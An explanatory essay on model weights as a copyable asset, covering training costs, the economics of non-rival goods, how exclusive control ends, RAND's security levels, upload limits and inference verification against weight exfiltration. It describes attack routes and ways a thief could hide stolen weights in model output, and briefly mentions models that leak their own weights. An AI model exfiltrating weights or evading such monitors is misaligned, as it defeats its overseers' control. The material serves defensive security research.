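# Model Weights as a Copyable Asset: Can Power Built on Them Last?

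## What model weights are, and how copying them differs from seizing land or oil

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. Anyone with the weights, modest supporting code and enough computing power can run the model. Developers keep the weights in ordinary computer files, which cost almost nothing to copy.

Weights are an unusual basis for power because a rival can get them by copying a file, which leaves the owner's file unchanged, whereas land or oil usually has to be taken from someone. A company or state that alone holds a frontier model, meaning one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, has an advantage in whatever the model does well, from writing software to scientific research. People who study the subject disagree about how long such an advantage can last, and much of the disagreement starts from what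 the file is and what it costs to make.

### From a training run to a file

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, works by arithmetic. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It multiplies these by other numbers, adds the results, and repeats the process through dozens of layers until it has a probability for every token that might come next. The numbers it multiplies by are the weights, also called parameters. In the model card *Kimi K3*, the Chinese company Moonshot (2026) reports that its largest model at the time had 93 layers and 2.8 trillion parameters.

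Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. The developer then runs text through the program in batches. For each token, the program calculates −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The average of these values is the loss, which is zero if every correct token was given *p* = 1 and rises as those probabilities fall. The program then uses calculus to find whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower the loss, and adjusts all the weights slightly at once. It repeats this with each new batch, over trillions of tokens.

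That stage is pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, distinguishes it from a second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This changes the same weights, and the effect can be large. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites Anthropic data showing that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index of ability.

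When training stops, the weights are fixed and the developer saves them to a file. RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organisation that studied how to secure weights, explains why this file matters more than anything else the developer holds. Without it, reproducing the weights means assembling the computing power, data and improvements in method all over again. Someone who has the file needs only the computing power to run it and the architecture, which is the plan of the layers that determines which number goes where. RAND thinks the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, since an engineer can memorise it. A thief might also infer it from the structure of the weights.

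Running a trained model is called inference. The chips load the weights into memory and use them to process text, producing one token per pass without changing the file. Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any given token, but the selection changes from token to token, so all of them must be available. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes large gains in mathematics, software and science from letting models use more computing power on intermediate steps before they answer. Two holders of the same file may therefore get rather different results, depending on how much computing power they use.

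Many developers keep the weights file on their servers and sell inference: customers send text to the servers and receive text back. Other developers publish the file for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.

### What the file costs to make and to copy

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot stores them in a four-bit format, at roughly half a byte each, so the file is about 1.4 terabytes. A link that carries 10 gigabits per second can copy it in about 19 minutes, and a 1-gigabit link in about three hours.

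These figures assume that the link runs at full speed and the owner notices nothing. RAND says the size of frontier models helps the defender, because moving terabytes is easier to spot or block than moving a page of notes. Still, the transfer itself takes only a few hours on a good connection.

Training a model, by contrast, is expensive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that xAI spent $490 million training Grok 4, a model from 2025. The estimate assumes about 246 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, at a rental price of around $2 an hour. The number of hours is uncertain because Epoch AI had to infer it largely from xAI's vague public statements. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts Epoch AI's figures for the most expensive training run to date and finds that the record rose from under a million dollars a decade ago to hundreds of millions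 now.

Not every leading model costs that much. According to Radar Digital, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, to train. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, though a reply there points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula that turns such a number into money:

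cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × share of that speed achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 112 million chip-hours and cost about $225 million, assuming chips with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second that achieve a quarter of that speed in practice and cost $2 an hour. The range of speeds and prices that Denain and Wu allow for pretraining gives a cost of about $120 million to $560 million. Reinforcement learning would raise the cost because it uses chips less efficiently. Anthropic's own chips and prices surely differ, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

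The final training run is also only a small part of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, and that under 10% of it went into the final runs of models it released. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were about 23% and 12%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released. The weights contain the benefit of all those experiments, so a thief who copies them gains far more than the price of one training run. But the file doesn't record which ideas failed or what the developer plans to try next.

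### Rival and excludable goods

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one party's use leaves less of it for others, and excludable if its holder can stop others from using it, whether by locks, law or secrecy. The two properties are independent, so there are four kinds of good.

| | Excludable | Not excludable |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | Land, oil in a tank, an army | Fish in the open sea |
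| Non-rival | A trade secret, unpublished model weights | A published theorem, the weights of an open-weight model |

Land is the clearest example of a good that is both rival and excludable, because two farmers cannot grow different crops in the same field and a fence can keep one of them out. Oil is rival because a barrel can be burned only once. An army is rival because a division guarding one border cannot guard another, even though the safety it provides covers everyone behind the border. A theorem is neither rival nor excludable, since any number of people can use it and nobody can stop them after it is published. A trade secret such as a recipe is as easy to share as a theorem, but it earns money for its owner only while the owner keeps it secret.

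Weights belong with the trade secret for as long as the owner's controls hold. If somebody posts them online, they move permanently to the theorem's cell of the table, whereas oil stays in the same cell even when it is stolen. The chips that run the weights are as rival as oil, because a chip busy with one party's work can't do another's at the same time.

Paul Romer built a theory of economic growth on this property in "Endogenous Technological Change" (1990). He started from the premise that instructions for making things differ from the things themselves, because once someone has paid the fixed cost of working the instructions out, people can follow them repeatedly at no further cost. Write output as F(A, X), where A is the non-rival design and X is all the rival inputs, such as labour and machines. A firm that wants to double its output can build a second identical factory and use the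 same design in it, so F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X). If competition makes firms pay every rival input what it adds to output, those payments use up all the revenue, leaving nothing to pay for A. Whoever financed the design can recover the money only by charging more than the running cost, which requires some power to keep others from using the design.

Romer's model fits AI closely, with the weights file as the non-rival input A, and chips and electricity as the rival inputs X. A second data centre with the same weights does as much work as the first and needs no second training run. The developer has to recover the hundreds of millions spent on training by charging more for inference than it costs to run, and that margin shrinks once a competitor can offer an equal model. Romer also observed that excludability depends on technology and law. He gave the example of computer code, which encryption,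 copy protection or a ban on copying can make excludable. Weights are non-rival by nature, but their owner has to keep them excludable, at a cost, and can fail.

In "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention" (1962), Kenneth Arrow explained why information is hard to sell. Information costs little to pass on, so once it exists society does best to spread it freely, but then nobody has a reason to pay for producing it. Arrow also noted that buyers cannot judge what information is worth before seeing it and have no need to pay once they have seen it, and that using information productively tends to reveal some of it.

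AI companies have largely avoided the first problem by letting customers try the model and pay for its answers without handing over the weights. They still face the second problem in full, because every answer they sell reveals something about the model that produced it, and a competitor can collect millions of answers and train on them.

### Losing an asset and losing a lead

Stealing a model's weights by copying them leaves the owner's file intact, so for some uses the owner loses almost nothing. A hospital that uses a model to read scans can read them just as well after another hospital gets a copy.

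Power is different because it depends on what others have, so an owner can lose its lead while keeping the model. Suppose a state holds a model that finds flaws in software better than any other, and a rival state steals the weights. The first state's model works as well as before, but the rival can now use its copy to find and repair flaws in its own systems and to look for flaws in the first state's. In a market, two sellers with equal models bid the price down towards the cost of running them, and only the seller that trained the model has training costs to recover. A government that relies on a model to watch or persuade its opponents is worse off once they can run it too.

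The arithmetic of a lead is not the arithmetic of a stockpile. Say the owner has 100 barrels of oil and the rival 80. If the rival seizes 20, the positions reverse, 80 to 100. Now let the numbers stand for the ability of each side's best model. The rival copies the better one and the score is 100 to 100. Theft of weights alone can draw a rival level, and cannot put the rival in front. (The rival might still pull ahead by running the model on more chips, but then the chips did it.)

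Other differences favour the thief. The owner of stolen oil can see that it is gone, but copying a file leaves the original in place, so its owner may not notice the theft. An army can retake land, but no one can be sure of recovering every copy of the weights, because a thief who returns or deletes one may have kept another. A thief can also give the weights to allies and still keep a copy.

One difference favours the owner. The thief gets only the model as it was when copied, while the owner still has the staff, the unpublished methods and, quite possibly, a better model half trained. Nicolas (2026) argues similarly in *The moat is moot*, a blog essay about the value of AI companies. He accepts that individual models become commodities, but thinks companies' value depends on who stays ahead in a race, which people miss when they look for a defensible position. This is plausible as an account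 of company profits, provided the next model arrives soon enough. It is less comforting where a single use of the stolen model could do lasting damage, because training a better model later does not undo an attack.

### How exclusivity ends, and where opinions divide

An owner can lose sole possession of a model's abilities in four ways: theft, a leak, deliberate release and approximation.

In a theft, someone copies the weights from the owner's systems without permission, which security specialists call exfiltration, and keeps the copy for private use. One rival gains, and then has the same reasons as the owner to keep the weights from everyone else.

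A leak makes the weights public against the owner's will. Weak competitors can get them as easily as strong ones, and nobody can retrieve all the copies. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

An owner who deliberately releases a model, as Moonshot did, at least chooses when to publish the file and writes the licence. RAND notes that guarding particular copies is pointless after that.

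In approximation, a rival builds a similar model without obtaining the owner's file, either by training on the outputs of the owner's model (distillation) or by arriving at similar methods independently. Denain and Wu list several ways followers learn from leaders, including publications, rumours, close study of a model's behaviour and simply knowing that something is possible. The rival's model has different weights but, to some degree, similar abilities. Securing the owner's file does little to prevent this. Approximation can also be worse for the owner than theft in one respect, because a rival who has worked out how to train such a model is better placed to train the next one.

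Opinions on what all this means for power fall into roughly five positions, which overlap enough that one person can hold several.

1. Exclusive control cannot last, because a file that copies so easily will get out sooner or later, and rivals will come close to it even if it does not.
2. Weights can stay exclusive, because a few very large files in a few data centres are easier to guard than most secrets, if the owner is willing to pay for serious security.
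3. The file is not where the power lies, since a copy is worth little to anyone who lacks the chips to run it at scale and the means to train its successor.
4. Copying strengthens whoever holds the weights, because the holder can turn one trained model into as many running copies as the chips allow, and so needs the cooperation of fewer people.
5. A leak could check a company or government that had gathered too much power, although opponents of this view expect it to arm dangerous people and leave the powerful where they were.

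## The view that exclusive control of weights cannot last

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argues that nobody can control the spread of a model once someone outside the company has it. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the machine learning teaching group fast.ai, was opposing proposals to license the developers of frontier models. Models are "just a bunch of numbers", he wrote, so whoever gets one can pass it to friends for free. He expected restrictions to make things worse. A company that sells access through a chat window keeps the full model for itself, and because the full model can do far more than the window allows, everyone who wants money or power has a reason to go after it.

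In *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, the security researcher Alec Muffett reviews RAND's recommendations, such as keeping every copy on a few monitored machines and giving fewer staff access. He would apply them to a company's HR database, but calls them "utterly useless in the real world" for frontier weights. Fortune (2024) reported a similar verdict from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who compared the security of American AI labs to Swiss cheese.

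Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, half-jokingly calls these people "security doomers" in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. They think that nobody can protect AI systems from theft by a capable state, or that protecting them would slow research too much to be worth it. Brundage disagrees but sets out their case fairly.

Muffett's main evidence is the history of Unix, an operating system that belonged to AT&T. Universities needed the source code for research, so AT&T let them have it under strict legal terms, which they largely ignored. Programmers copied the code and hoarded it. Then Linux, a free replacement, became good enough around 1995, and the secret stopped mattering. This precedent is weaker than Muffett suggests. By his own dates the "pointless" controls lasted about twenty years, and they ended because other people wrote a substitute, with the leaked printouts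 playing little part. (Copy protection for software has a longer and messier record.)

### One success is enough

A defender has to stop every attempt to steal the weights, because an attacker who succeeds once has the file. Brundage adds that attackers have many possible ways in and, if they are states, a great deal of money. Stuxnet, the sabotage program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, reportedly cost around a billion dollars. RAND's top class of attack involves roughly a thousand specialists spending years and up to $1 billion on one operation.

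A popular model has to be loaded into the memory of many chips, so its weights can't be locked in a vault like a file nobody uses. A server with eight chips of 192 gigabytes each has about 1.5 terabytes of memory, just enough for one copy of Kimi K3. A company that served the model from 80,000 such chips might have thousands of copies in use at once, some in other companies' buildings. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

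The danger depends more on how many different ways there are to reach the weights than on how many copies exist, so counting copies overstates it. Ten thousand servers with the same protections can all be equally safe, but every extra company brings its own administrators, repair staff and suppliers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI, warns that Chinese-made components in American data centres could contain hidden sabotage, and that Beijing can pressure lab employees through their families and finances.

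People on opposite sides of the argument over open-weight models agree that publication is permanent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in a July 2026 company statement that released weights "cannot be withdrawn". *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from NVIDIA and other companies defending such models, concedes that a released model is beyond its developer's control. Stephen Casper, who works on AI safeguards at MIT, found some 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that users had altered to remove the safeguards. He describes them in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk whose full title calls these models inevitable.

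The attacker therefore has the advantage over time, because a single theft can permanently end the owner's exclusive control, while a year without one only preserves it.

### The odds of no loss

Suppose that each of *n* holders has a chance *p* of losing its weights in any given year. One holder gets through one year with probability 1 − *p*, and through *t* years with probability (1 − *p*)^*t*. If the holders' fortunes are independent, the chance that none of them loses anything is

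P(no loss) = (1 − *p*)^(*nt*)

With *p* = 5%, the chance that none of four holders loses its weights over three years is 0.95¹², or about 54%. Each holder looks fairly safe on its own, but the chance of at least one loss is about 46%.

| Yearly risk per holder | No loss in 3 years (four holders) | No loss in 10 years (four holders) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 67% |
| 5% | 54% | 13% |
| 10% | 28% | 1% |

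Nobody has measured *p*. AI safety researchers have discussed an ambitious target of an 80 to 90% chance of withstanding a top state's best efforts for two years, which implies a yearly risk of theft of 5% to 11%. So the 5% in the example is closer to what good security might achieve than to what labs have today. The talk *AI Companies Are Not on Track to Secure Model Weights* puts most labs at level 2 or 3 on RAND's five-level security scale and suggests that reaching level 5 could take five years of research and development.

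The assumption of independence is wrong in several ways, and they don't all push in the same direction.

AI companies share software. Brundage mentions Kubernetes, a program for managing work across many servers, and a serious flaw in a program like that could expose all four holders in the same week. If each holder's own risk stays at 5% a year, shared flaws raise the chance of no loss in three years above 54%, because losses then tend to happen together. In the extreme case, any loss would hit all four holders at once, but the chance of no loss in three years would be 0.95³, or 86%.

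Uncertainty about *p* also helps the defender. Say the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, and is the same for every holder. The average is still 5%, but the chance of no loss over ten years rises from 13% to about 35%, since the world may turn out to be one in which theft is hard. A long run without a theft would be some evidence of that. (Only some, because a careful thief leaves no sign.)

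Attackers who choose their targets have the opposite effect. The formula treats theft as random, but a spy agency looks for the weakest holder. If three of four companies improve their security, the agency can spend its whole budget on the fourth, whose risk then rises even though its own security hasn't changed.

The formula counts a loss by any holder, which is the right test of whether frontier abilities stay within a small group. But a company that cares only about its own lead has an 86% chance of keeping its weights for three years at the same 5% risk, and it might not mind much if the fourth-best model leaks.

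### Other ways to the same ability

Even if a company gets its own *p* close to zero, people who hold this view argue that rivals will put their effort elsewhere. Andrew Lohn (2026), a security researcher, told a US congressional commission that China is pursuing expertise, hardware and models all at once. It recruits researchers with money through the Thousand Talents programme and puts pressure on others through Operation Fox Hunt. Lohn also mentions a leak of Anthropic's code that exposed a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product. A rival who read the code would know what to look out for, so the leak weakened Anthropic's defence against copying.

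Howard lists several ways to gain access to a model. People can spend "$100m or so" training their own or get a senior job at a company that already has one, and some may be willing to use bribery, blackmail or theft. Brundage adds that models can be distilled and that employees can take secrets with them when they change companies.

This shows that a single barrier is not enough, but barriers may still help, because the remaining routes may be slower, more expensive or worse. Amodei says that distillation lets Chinese developers get around part of the ban on selling them advanced chips and come within a few months of the American frontier, but that it cannot make them equal. Howard's $100 million figure is from 2023, and a leading model can now cost several times that, so fewer organisations can afford to build one.

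Those who cannot afford to build a frontier model can wait until its abilities cost less to match. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, distinguishes between controlling the frontier and controlling a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. She argues that the frontier costs more to reach every year, while the cost of matching a fixed level falls dramatically once somebody has reached it. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later, she says. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to worry about anyone who owned a large enough plot of soil.

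In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that controls on nuclear weapons work tolerably well because enriched uranium is hard to get, and that AI has no such bottleneck. They argue that the core techniques are well known and a determined state can match frontier abilities within months, so attempts at containment would face "constant erosion". A single discovery that made training much cheaper could undo the effort. They regard export controls on chips, the obvious candidate for a bottleneck, as reasonable for keeping a lead but far less effective at keeping dangerous abilities from spreading. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, similarly expect control over the spread of AI to become less feasible as the number of developers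 grows.

This is the strongest part of the case because it doesn't depend on *p*. Even if perfect security let an owner keep exclusive control of its file forever, the owner would still lose its monopoly on what the file can do. But Toner's distinction also limits the conclusion, because every ability may spread while the same company stays ahead year after year with something newer.

### Secrecy for six months at a time

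The faster rivals catch up by themselves, the less theft matters, so the two halves of the fragility argument are in tension. A defender of exclusive control can point out that if rivals will catch up in six months anyway, the weights only have to stay secret for six months. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, puts the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones at about six months and says it has held for several years. At a yearly risk of 5%, an owner has a 97% chance of getting through half a year without a theft, and the chance that none of four owners has a theft in that time is 90%.

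A short lead can also be very valuable. Mark Zuckerberg, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (2026), says that competitors copy and absorb innovations within months, but that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable" because people want the best model available. Toner calls the gap an adaptation buffer, meaning time to repair software or stockpile protective equipment before attackers get the same abilities. A government that used the time well would still have the repaired software after the lead ended.

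People who think exclusivity is fragile can reasonably reply that power its owner must win again every six months is itself fragile, since one failed training run or a few departures could end it. A 5% yearly risk is also a poor guide to the risk for the model that matters most. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *Lock Down the Labs* that it hardly matters if someone steals GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. He worries about the theft of artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most of what people can. A state that thought a rival was close to building one would presumably assign its best people to steal it, and six months might be plenty of time.

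The answer cannot cover a lead that grows. Zuckerberg considers an AI system that improves itself and finds a way to get a hundred times as much intelligence out of the same electricity. With only a fraction of the world's chips, its owner could overtake everyone else combined. One remedy he suggests is for several labs to reach this point at around the same time. That is plausible with gaps of a few months between labs, but it isn't guaranteed. If it doesn't happen, it would help little that exclusive control would otherwise have ended within a year.

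### A theft that stays secret

The fragility argument also tends to conflate the owner losing sole control with everyone gaining access. If a spy agency steals a model and keeps it secret, two parties hold it instead of one, which is bad for the owner but makes no difference to anyone else. Howard saw this himself and feared a world in which only groups rich enough to train a model, or unscrupulous enough to steal one, had it in full. Amodei likewise thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

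Two holders might work together to keep others out. A commenter on the forum post *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap* hopes that the United States and China will agree that only they may develop dangerous AI, but concedes that this looks unlikely at present.

One reply is that each additional holder is another target. If a theft raises the number of holders from four to five, the chance of no further loss over three years falls from 54% to 46%. This drop is modest and probably overestimated, since an intelligence service should be better at keeping secrets than a start-up.

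A better reply is that independent discovery gives many developers the ability whether or not the thief keeps quiet. But those developers need money and chips. Everyone else benefits only if somebody keeps publishing models close to the frontier, and governments could stop that. Alexander expects them to do so after the first serious attack with an open-weight model, and doubts that open weights will last. A ban in one country would not bind developers in another, so it may achieve less than he expects. Still, the spread of frontier abilities to the public depends on companies that choose to give their models away, and they could change their minds.

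## The view that weights can be kept exclusive

Brundage accepts much of what the pessimists say about security, but thinks a company can protect its weights even if it gives up on most of its other secrets. An employee can memorise an idea for training better models, since it fits in a sentence or two, and he suspects that protecting most such ideas would cost too much. But nobody can memorise terabytes of weights, and few people need to read them, because customers and most researchers only need the model's answers.

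He would be satisfied if stealing the weights cost much more than training an equivalent model. In his sketch of a secure data centre, weights can leave only if several people approve. The cables carry recognised kinds of traffic up to a daily limit, and anything else triggers a review. Nobody can get near the chips without being watched.

Brundage's precedents are nuclear weapons, which governments keep locked up yet ready to use, and the private keys behind secure websites, which would be worth billions to a thief. Neither is a perfect match. The most valuable of those keys are mostly kept offline and used to sign something only occasionally, whereas a popular model answers customers all day. But the keys show that an organisation can keep a secret that the whole world relies on.

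Giving up on the ideas is a large concession, since rivals could then use them to reach the same abilities without the file.

### RAND's list of attacks and its five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to get at model weights, sorted into nine groups. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting a software flaw or tricking an employee out of a password. Others include bribery, extortion, tampering with equipment before delivery, picking up a computer's electromagnetic emissions and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the great majority of these methods somewhere.

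RAND also sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and defines a security level to match each one.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try everyone at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
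| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies, which can mount over 100 a year | Hardware limits on output, encryption during use, four layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

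The definitions are cautious. An SL4 system can "likely" stop most attacks in its class, and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of those in its own class. Even at the top level, the yearly risk of theft would be low but not zero.

A company also can't make up for a gap in one place by spending more somewhere else, because even perfect software won't stop a bribed technician. RAND judged eight of the 38 methods probably infeasible for anyone below the level of a state agency, so a company that has planned only for criminals may never have considered them.

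RAND's experts mostly agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed deeply about the two highest. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND itself concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

### Why SL5 takes years to prepare

In March 2026 a task force published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of what SL5 would require. Its 43 controls are written as additions to a catalogue of security rules from NIST, the US standards agency. About 100 specialists contributed, including security engineers from frontier labs. The draft leaves out many necessary measures because it concentrates on those a company must start years in advance.

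For example, the draft has companies build to the rules that US intelligence agencies follow for rooms holding their most sensitive material. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell with radio shielding, and people enter through pairs of interlocking doors. Builders have to design most of this in from the start.

Chips take even longer. An SL5 chip would have to run only signed code, detect tampering and stop its host computer from reading its memory. Manufacturers settle such features before a design goes to the factory, so a lab that asks for them once the chip is on sale has to wait for a later generation.

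Staffing also takes time. The draft puts every job in one of five tiers, with deeper background checks and closer monitoring at each step up. Only people in the top tier may enter the secure rooms unescorted, always at least two at a time, and the company rescreens them every 13 months. The company would need enough of these people before it could run the building.

The aim is for labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. That may be too late, because the draft's main use case is a lab close to automating AI research, and OpenAI, according to the draft, expects to have automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the group, warns in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that on the default path AI will probably reach that point before anyone achieves SL5.

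The draft also describes a network with no outside connection, which could not serve customers. Thiergart and colleagues expect a lab at that stage to get more value from using its best model for research than from selling access. They may be right, but a company that still wanted to sell access would need a defence that protects the weights while letting the model's answers leave the network.

### A large file and a narrow exit

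In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt proposes that a company could cap the data leaving its servers at a level that meets its customers' needs but is far too low to upload terabytes of weights quickly. Even an attacker who had taken over every server would have to wait for the slow upload or physically carry the file out of the building.

If the file has *M* bytes, the service sends *B* bytes a second, and the thief can use a fraction *f* of that for stolen data, the theft takes

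T = M ÷ (B × f)

Suppose a service sends out 40 megabytes of text a second, roughly ten million tokens, and runs a model of 2.8 terabytes, the size of one with as many parameters as Kimi K3 stored at one byte each. If the thief could use the whole output (*f* = 1), the theft would take (2.8 × 10¹²) ÷ (4 × 10⁷) = 70,000 seconds, or about 19 hours. No customer would get an answer during that time, and somebody would presumably notice. A thief who hid the data in a thousandth of the output would need 70 million seconds, or a little over two years.

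A slow theft gives the owner more time to catch it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes a fixed chance of detection each day, which compounds like the yearly risk of theft. At 1% a day, a thief would almost certainly go undetected for 19 hours, but would have only about a 0.03% chance of going undetected for two years, and by then the model would also be out of date.

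Greenblatt hoped for a stricter cap, one so low that a model's total permitted output over its lifetime would be smaller than the weight file. He reasons that a company has little reason to spend vastly more on running its best model than on training it, since at some point the money would be better spent on a better model. Total output should therefore be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than the weights. The service in the example sends out about 450 times the file's size each year, so it would have to cut its traffic greatly before the cap alone could protect the weights.

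The company could cut the amount of data it sends out by quite a lot. It doesn't have to send back the customer's own text or most of the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Researchers who generate huge amounts of text can work in a neighbouring building under the same restrictions. The company can also compress the answers by placing the same weak model, one it wouldn't mind losing, on both sides of the exit. Wherever the weak model can predict the next word, the company has to send almost no data.

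In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed answers to about 3% of their original size by first asking the model for a shorter version. At 3%, the example service could send its answers at 1.2 megabytes a second, and a thief who used all of that capacity would need 27 days to take the weights. They also tried a more extreme method, in which a small model asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions and the large model sends back only ten bits. This closed 23% to 72% of the gap between the two models on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. On most of the tests, though, the small model did about as well when it answered its own questions, so the ten bits probably contributed little.

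Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply rule out theft over the network, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. In a later comment on the forum LessWrong, where he had posted the same essay (Greenblatt, 2024), he said he found the idea somewhat less compelling because developers were moving to smaller models. A reviewer there replied that models would grow again from 2026, and Kimi K3 is some evidence for that.

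The method suits text best, because images and video need far more bandwidth. Brown and colleagues also found that weights compress far more than defenders had assumed, so a limit based on their stored file size would be too high. RAND's experts had already disagreed about output limits in 2024. Some called them incredibly useful, while others said they would fail to stop theft and would badly hamper legitimate use.

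### Checking the answers

The two-year figure is based on the assumption that the thief gets only a thousandth of the output. The owner doesn't have to rely on that assumption, because legitimate traffic from a language model is unusually predictable.

A model picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it calculates, and the computer generates the random numbers from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who repeats the calculation with the same weights, question and seed should get nearly the same answer. A thief who hides data in an answer has to change some of its tokens, and repeating the calculation on a second machine can reveal which tokens don't match.

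Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) built such a test in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. A separate server scores how likely each token would have been if the model had run honestly. The server can't require an exact match because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so a thief still has a little room to hide data in the tokens. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the test cut that room to under 0.5% of the information sent, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. That slows a thief down more than 200-fold, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one.

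At 0.5% of the example service's output, the theft would take about 160 days. This is much less than two years, but the estimate is based on a measured limit. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by six months, so the thief would finish at about the time a free model of similar ability came out.

The attacker must not control the checking server. That server also needs its own copy of the weights, which the company then has to guard too. The method covers only what leaves in the model's answers, not a stolen backup or a drive that someone carries out. The paper also excludes models that give away their own weights as part of their intended behaviour. The largest model tested was about a hundredth the size of Kimi K3.

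### Protection inside the chip

Other defences try to stop an attacker from reading the weights. A chip normally holds the weights in readable form while it works, so someone who takes over the computer around it may be able to copy them. With confidential computing, the weights stay encrypted everywhere except inside the chip. The owner releases the decryption key only after the chip supplies signed proof of its identity and the software it is running.

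RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next step, though it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked it fourth in importance among AI security measures.

The owner has to trust the chip's maker and everyone who handled the chip before it arrived. The protection also fails if an attacker can open the chip and read it directly, or combine approved programs in a way that leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor to keep their memory private, and that commercial products generally aren't guaranteed to withstand physical attack.

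A tamper-proof module for weights, which came eighth in the same ranking, would go further. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in sealed devices that can use a key but have no command to export it. RAND recommended developing something similar for AI models. A module for Kimi K3 would have to store 1.4 terabytes of weights, rather than a few short keys, and have enough computing power to run the model. The design depends on engineers being able to seal that much hardware while keeping it cool and in working order.

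*AI Security Priorities* was written partly by three employees of Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI labs, and it discloses that some of its recommendations could bring Irregular business. The people consulted for the paper set the rankings, though Irregular's researchers helped design the process.

### What it would cost

The main drawback is slower research. Brundage says that a measure that cut a company's pace by half, or annoyed its researchers so much that they left for a competitor, would be untenable. Most measures do far less harm than that on their own, but the combined harm of adopting all of them at once would be noticeable. Under the SL5 draft, nobody could write and run code interactively on the machines that hold the weights, because every program would first have to pass testing and get a cryptographic signature. Each set of those machines would also have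 to stay in one building, and any large transfer between buildings would have to go by encrypted drive. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might make training one model across several sites infeasible.

Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people authorised to access them falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. Good software for using the weights without reading them would make the cut easier, but limiting access to so few people also concentrates control inside the company.

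Companies have a weak incentive to pay these costs. Brundage notes that the public may never learn of a theft, in which case national security could suffer while the company loses nothing. He wants governments to help fund the research and companies to share the results, so that companies don't each have to solve the same problems alone.

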